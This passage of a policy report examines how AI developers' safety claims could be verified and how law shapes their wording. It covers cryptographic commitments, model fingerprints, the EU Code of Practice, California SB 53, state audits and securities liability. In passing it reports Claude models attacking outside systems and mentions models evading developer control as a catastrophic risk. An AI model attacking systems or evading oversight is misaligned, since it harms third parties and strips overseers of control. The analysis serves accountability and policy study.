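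Before the date, readers can check only that the promise exists and is specific. Afterwards, they can examine the evidence and judge whether METR interpreted it well. That would be too late to influence the original decision, but it would help readers decide how much to trust METR's next report.

McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would share its own analysis of the speed of progress "in the coming weeks". This promise is useful, but it has no fixed date and does not commit Anthropic to releasing the evidence it removed from METR's report. A commitment to release that evidence should include a date, a list of the material by category, and the names or roles of those who may delay its release.

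A company could also prove later that it had not altered the evidence in the meantime. It would use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a secure function nobody can feasibly find another file that matches. On the day of the report, the company would publish:

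fingerprint = H(random string + withheld document)

Once the random string and the document were public, anyone could recompute the fingerprint and check it against the one published earlier. A long random string makes it impractical to guess a short secret. Without one, if the document contained only a speed-up between 1.00 and 3.00, a competitor could compute the fingerprints of all 201 possible figures and find the match.

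The fingerprint shows that the released document is the one the company had on the earlier date, but not that its figures were correct or that the company included everything.

### Unredacted copies for regulators

A regulator with an unredacted copy could compare it with the public version and ask the company about any differences. In August, for example, it could have asked Anthropic why the word "plausible" had disappeared from the company's public account of the speed-up. An agency with legal powers could also demand underlying records, which a reviewer who depends on the company's consent cannot do. Whether a company must hand over redacted material depends on the law.

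If a company announces that a regulator has the full report, readers learn only that the regulator received it. The agency may not have read the report, may lack staff who understand it, or may have found a problem that it is not allowed to discuss, so readers should not take its silence as approval. Readers would learn more if the agency stated, in a short public notice, which version it had examined, whether it considered the redactions justified, and whether the public conclusions matched the private ones.

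### Proof of which model the reviewer tested

Cryptography can also address the narrower question of whether the reviewer tested the same model that the company released. The reviewer would compute a fingerprint of the tested model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and publish it with the results. The company would publish a fingerprint of the released model's weights. If the fingerprints matched, readers would know, without seeing the weights, that both parties were referring to the same file.

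They would still have to trust that the company was running that file. Specialised hardware can sign a statement of which software and weights it has loaded, and users could check the signature when they connect to the model. This moves some of the trust from the developer to the maker of the hardware and whoever secures it. A zero-knowledge proof can in principle show that a particular model produced a particular test score without revealing the model, but it requires so much extra computation that it is hard to use for a full set of tests on a frontier model.

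Matching weights also don't show that two products are equally safe. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with different filters, so their weights could have the same fingerprint. The fingerprint would have to cover the filters and their settings too, and the company would have to publish a new one after every change. If Anthropic had fingerprinted only its models' weights, the check would have passed throughout the eleven months when its biological filters were off on the contractor platforms.

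None of this would have made METR's November estimate much easier to check, because METR was estimating how fast a whole company was working. A fingerprint can identify a model or preserve a withheld document, but it doesn't let readers check whether the document supports METR's conclusion that AI caused most of the acceleration.

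## What the law requires and how liability shapes the wording

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require developers to report how they assess catastrophic risk. The European rules require developers to explain most of the reasoning behind a release, but mainly to a regulator. The American state laws make companies publish a report but require little reasoning in it. American companies can also face a lawsuit or a penalty for describing a risk misleadingly, which affects what their lawyers will let them write.

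### The European Model Report

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties, but companies may choose another, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission could not demand information or order recalls until 2 August 2026.

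A company that follows the code's Safety and Security chapter must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The part called "Reasons for proceeding" must contain:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold;
- a description of how the company decided to proceed, including whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision.

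A safety margin is the room a company leaves for error. It has to allow for tests that failed to draw out a model's full abilities, how accurate similar assessments have been, and safeguards that someone bypasses or switches off. To allow for safeguards being bypassed or switched off, a company has to ask where its filters are running. Anthropic did not ask this about its contractor platforms until April 2026.

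If one of these conditions occurs, the company must update the report. It must also do so after serious incidents and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable models. When a company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. These rules would keep a judgement current, but they also give the company a reason to list few conditions and word them loosely, since each precise condition may later force it to reopen the assessment.

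The company must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random samples make it harder for the company to show the regulator only flattering examples. But the company may still express its risk estimate in words, such as "moderate", so the code does not solve the problem of undefined ratings.

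Outside evaluators must test the model unless it is about as safe as one already assessed, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators must be independent of the company in their finances, operations and management. An evaluator that relied on free access to a company's models for its other research might struggle to meet that condition.

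The company must include or link to the evaluators' available reports, as far as confidentiality allows, and doing so does not imply endorsement. The code does not similarly warn readers that the evaluators may not endorse the company's conclusion. It also does not directly bind whoever provides assurance. As Gomez and colleagues point out, the company itself must allocate that responsibility.

The AI Office receives the full report by the time the model goes on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. A company acting in good faith can get up to 15 more business days, but must without delay send an interim version that includes its reasons for proceeding. Companies have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and companies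 may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Its readers may therefore never see the conditions that would reverse the company's safety judgement.

### What California makes companies publish

California's law on frontier AI, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. They may do this in a system card.

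A company could probably satisfy these requirements in three sentences saying that it assessed the risk under its framework, that it found the risk low, and that two outside organisations tested the model. It would not have to explain how it got from the results to the rating, or say whether the outside organisations agreed.

The definition of catastrophic risk also requires a judgement that readers may miss. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the law, defines the term as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including expert-level help with weapons and a model evading its developer's control. The definition gives no probability, and it excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible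 in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A company that decides its model's biology answers resemble published textbooks can leave that risk out of the summary without disclosing that decision.

When a company materially changes its safety framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so the state may receive judgements about a model like Anthropic's Model 2 that the public does not see.

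Developers may redact the documents they publish under the law to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the removed text for five years. They do not have to disclose whether a conclusion depended on that text, though METR did so in its review of Anthropic's research speed.

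The table compares the European and Californian requirements with the eight fields proposed earlier for reporting a safety judgement.

| Field | European report to the AI Office | Californian public report |
|---|---|---|
| Question decided | Yes: are the systemic risks acceptable? | Partly: what the company assessed under its own framework |
| Conclusion and its use | Yes | Partly: a summary of the results |
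| Evidence on both sides | Partly: all relevant results, but not sorted for and against | No |
| What remains open | Yes: assumptions, uncertainties and limits of safeguards | No |
| Alternatives rejected | No | No |
| Who decided and dissented | Partly: how the company decided, but not who dissented | No |
| What would reverse it | Yes | No |
| What outsiders checked | Yes | Partly: the extent of their involvement |

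*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify it. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic.

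### Audits in New York, Illinois and Washington

New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 and became the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* treats the Illinois audit requirement as the first of any kind.

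According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, Illinois's audits will begin in January 2028, when developers must also start publishing a safety framework and transparency reports. Auditors will examine whether developers comply with their own frameworks. The public will get redacted summaries, while the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will get the full audit reports.

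TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The audits' focus on compliance partly addresses this, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests and obtained the approvals that its framework requires. But the objection still applies where a framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, as OpenAI's does. The auditor must then either judge what is sufficient or check only that the right people made that judgement. Checking only that is much easier, but a reader of the published summary could think the auditor had judged the safeguards sufficient.

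The federal government had no comparable public requirement in August 2026, when *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) described its plans. An executive order from June provides for voluntary government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The White House has said it will keep the review framework secret. De Mooy expects that companies could advertise that they had completed the review, although customers would not know what the government had tested or concluded. A pending bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require independent audits. Anthropic also shared a draft bill with Congress that, according to Mowshowitz, would have replaced much of the states' law with federal rules.

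### When a sincere opinion misleads

California bans frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The ban covers statements anywhere, including interviews and blog posts. California also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Illinois's ban begins in January 2027, a year before its reporting duties.

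A false test score clearly breaks such a rule, but "we judge the risk to be low" is an opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court set a detailed precedent for opinions in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had written in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling securities to the public, that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued Omnicare under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which makes companies liable for misleading registration statements even if they did not intend to deceive.

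The Court decided that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. An opinion can still contain a false statement if the speaker does not hold it or supports it with a false fact. It can also mislead by omission, because investors may reasonably assume that a company made a serious inquiry before giving its opinion and that the opinion fairly fits what the company knows. A company that omits material facts contradicting those assumptions can be liable.

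The company does not have to disclose every contrary fact. In the Court's example, six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer doubts it. Leaving out the doubt would not make the company's opinion misleading, even if the junior lawyer turned out to be right. But a company that had not consulted a lawyer, or had ignored its lawyers' advice, could mislead investors by writing "we believe our conduct is lawful". Readers must also take account of the surrounding text, including hedges and disclaimers.

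Suppose a developer writes "we judge the risk to be low" in a registration statement. The table shows how the decision would apply to hypothetical facts, assuming they are material to investors.

| What happened | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The company made a careful assessment and a catastrophe followed anyway | Not misleading just because the opinion was wrong |
| The executives privately thought the risk was high | Untrue, because they misstated their own belief |
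| The company added "because our filters cover every platform", and they did not | Untrue, even if nobody at the company knew about the gap |
| Nobody had tested the model | Probably misleading, because readers would expect tests |
| One junior evaluator disagreed with six senior ones | Probably not misleading |
| The head of biosecurity had warned that the filters were inadequate | Possibly misleading, depending on the other advice and what the company disclosed |

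Anthropic's February 2026 staff survey was not part of a registration statement, but it shows how hard the middle cases are. The five participants who first gave less reassuring answers were 31% of the group, compared with 14% in the Court's example, but the Court set no numerical limit. It told the lower court to consider the status and expertise of a lawyer who had warned Omnicare about one contract, and what other legal information the company had. Anthropic could also argue that the five had misunderstood the question or changed their minds. It would have more trouble defending the statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, because that is a factual claim about the survey, not just an opinion about risk, and one participant never answered directly.

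Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". This matched the company's private estimate but left out the uncertainty. If the sentence had been in a registration statement, a court would have to decide whether the omitted uncertainty contradicted what investors would infer from the sentence and whether it mattered to them.

Justice Scalia agreed with the result in *Omnicare* but objected to the majority's test for omissions. He argued that people who rely on an expert's opinion also rely on the expert's view of how much investigation is enough. Under that test, he warned, plaintiffs who could not attack an opinion for being wrong would attack the investigation behind it. His objection applies strongly to AI, where evaluators disagree about how much testing justifies a rating of "low". But the majority also said that an industry's customs help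 shape readers' expectations. If outside review becomes normal for frontier models, a developer that publishes a bare rating without any review will be more likely to mislead readers.

### Anthropic's share sale and the FTC inquiry

Section 11 became relevant to frontier AI safety claims in autumn 2026, when Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement for its first public sale of shares. Once a registration statement takes effect, Section 11 lets buyers sue the company, its directors and the banks that underwrite the sale over material misstatements in it. A sentence that Anthropic had published for years in system cards would therefore carry a new legal risk if the company repeated it in the S-1. The State of AI similarly observes that Anthropic had risked little by talking about extinction before, but that the filing's warnings are representations to investors.

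Those warnings can be hard to reconcile with a low rating. In September, City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also stressed that the risk from current models was low. The two statements are consistent because the first is about future superintelligence, but an investor who read only the second could badly misunderstand what the company's experts believe. A filing that rated current models should therefore state the period the rating covers.

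Regulators, as well as investors, may read these disclosures and sue over them. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly sought documents about safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena is not a finding that either company misled anyone, but the FTC can use the inquiry to compare the companies' internal records with what they told customers.

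Under the FTC's long-standing test, a representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that affects their choices. The agency does not have to prove intent, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before they make them. Consumers may see only an announcement, so a caveat deep in a system card might protect a company less against the FTC than a hedge in a registration statement would against investors.

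Informal statements can also cause trouble. Mowshowitz relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, about a letter Anthropic wrote to Congress after Claude models attacked outside systems. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood" as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that position, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Because the letter gave an opinion about the cause of a safety failure, a court applying *Omnicare*'s reasoning would ask what the company had investigated and what it knew when it wrote the letter.

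### What safe harbours cover

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if the company meets certain conditions. The best-known one in American securities law, from the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, protects companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if they label the statements and add meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the company knew the statements were false.

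The Act's protection for forecasts would help an established listed company that published one about AI risk, but it excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not use it for forecasts in the S-1. Anthropic could still rely on the older principle that specific warnings can keep a forecast from misleading investors. Neither protection would excuse a false statement about the present, such as a claim that every platform has working filters.

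For statements made outside a registration statement, investors usually sue under Section 10 of the Securities Exchange Act, which requires proof that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* questions whether *Omnicare*'s test for omissions also applies to those cases.

California's ban has a different exception, for a statement made in good faith that "was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer has to satisfy both conditions, so sincerely believing a careless conclusion is not enough. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers added this exception by amendment and also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million per violation. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that the attorney general enforces the law. For a large developer,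 the maximum penalty for one violation would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so it may worry more about damage to its reputation than about the fine.

The European code does not offer companies a full safe harbour, because following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. It does protect some outside evaluators who test models after release. Companies promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for publishing findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, including the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

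### How liability changes what companies write

Liability gives companies one reason to disclose more and another to disclose less. The reason to disclose more is that, according to the Supreme Court, a company can avoid liability for omissions by disclosing the basis of its opinion or making clear how tentative it is. An entry that included the dissent, the weak evidence and the untested assumptions would do both. In the experiments with mock jurors described earlier, disclosure also tended to protect auditors when nobody could have measured the disputed figure precisely.

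Companies can also write as little as possible. One argument in the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that the ban on misleading statements encourages companies not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. They must still publish the required summaries, but they can leave out voluntary detail, such as Anthropic's disclosure that its senior staff disagreed about the August rating.

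*Omnicare* can also make precise wording riskier. The Court observed that a reader would infer a more detailed investigation from "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" than from a stated belief that supplies are sufficient. By the same reasoning, a developer that writes "about 1 in 10,000" implies that it did more work than one that writes "low". A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer the vaguer word, although it tells readers less. The developer could keep the number and reduce the risk by saying that it is a rough estimate and describing how staff reached it.

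Companies can also make fewer promises. OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match the three state laws. Calvin criticised Anthropic for creating a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility, a reasonable concern when methods change quickly. But if only the weaker document has legal force, a truthful claim of compliance gives the public less assurance than readers of the stronger policy might expect.

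### Should the law protect candid doubt?

The case for more protection starts from the fact that a company rarely gains customers by publishing its staff's doubts. The Supreme Court was sceptical that liability would silence companies, because sellers have strong economic reasons to say helpful things about their products, but those reasons apply to favourable opinions rather than doubts. If lawyers expect plaintiffs to use staff's doubts in court, they may advise staff not to write them down, which would leave the company's own decision-makers less well informed.

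Companies that follow the European code already recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Lawmakers could treat a published dissent the same way, so that plaintiffs could not use the disclosure itself as proof that the company's final decision was unreasonable.

Opponents can answer that honest companies already have enough protection, because *Omnicare* allows opinions to be wrong and California excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A broader immunity could also produce warnings that protect the company without informing anyone. If a developer could escape liability by writing that "all risk assessments are uncertain", it would have no reason to disclose that its main survey could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. Outsiders have few other ways to punish a misleading assessment, since most of the evidence is inside the company.

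A narrow protection from liability would answer most of these objections. It would cover specific, accurate disclosures of doubt, such as how many staff dissented and why, but not false statements, omitted evidence or generic warnings. A company would have to keep records supporting its disclosures and show them to a regulator on request. No law described here contains such a rule. The main weakness of this protection is that courts would have to decide which disclosures were specific enough, and companies might still prefer silence until the first few cases settled that.
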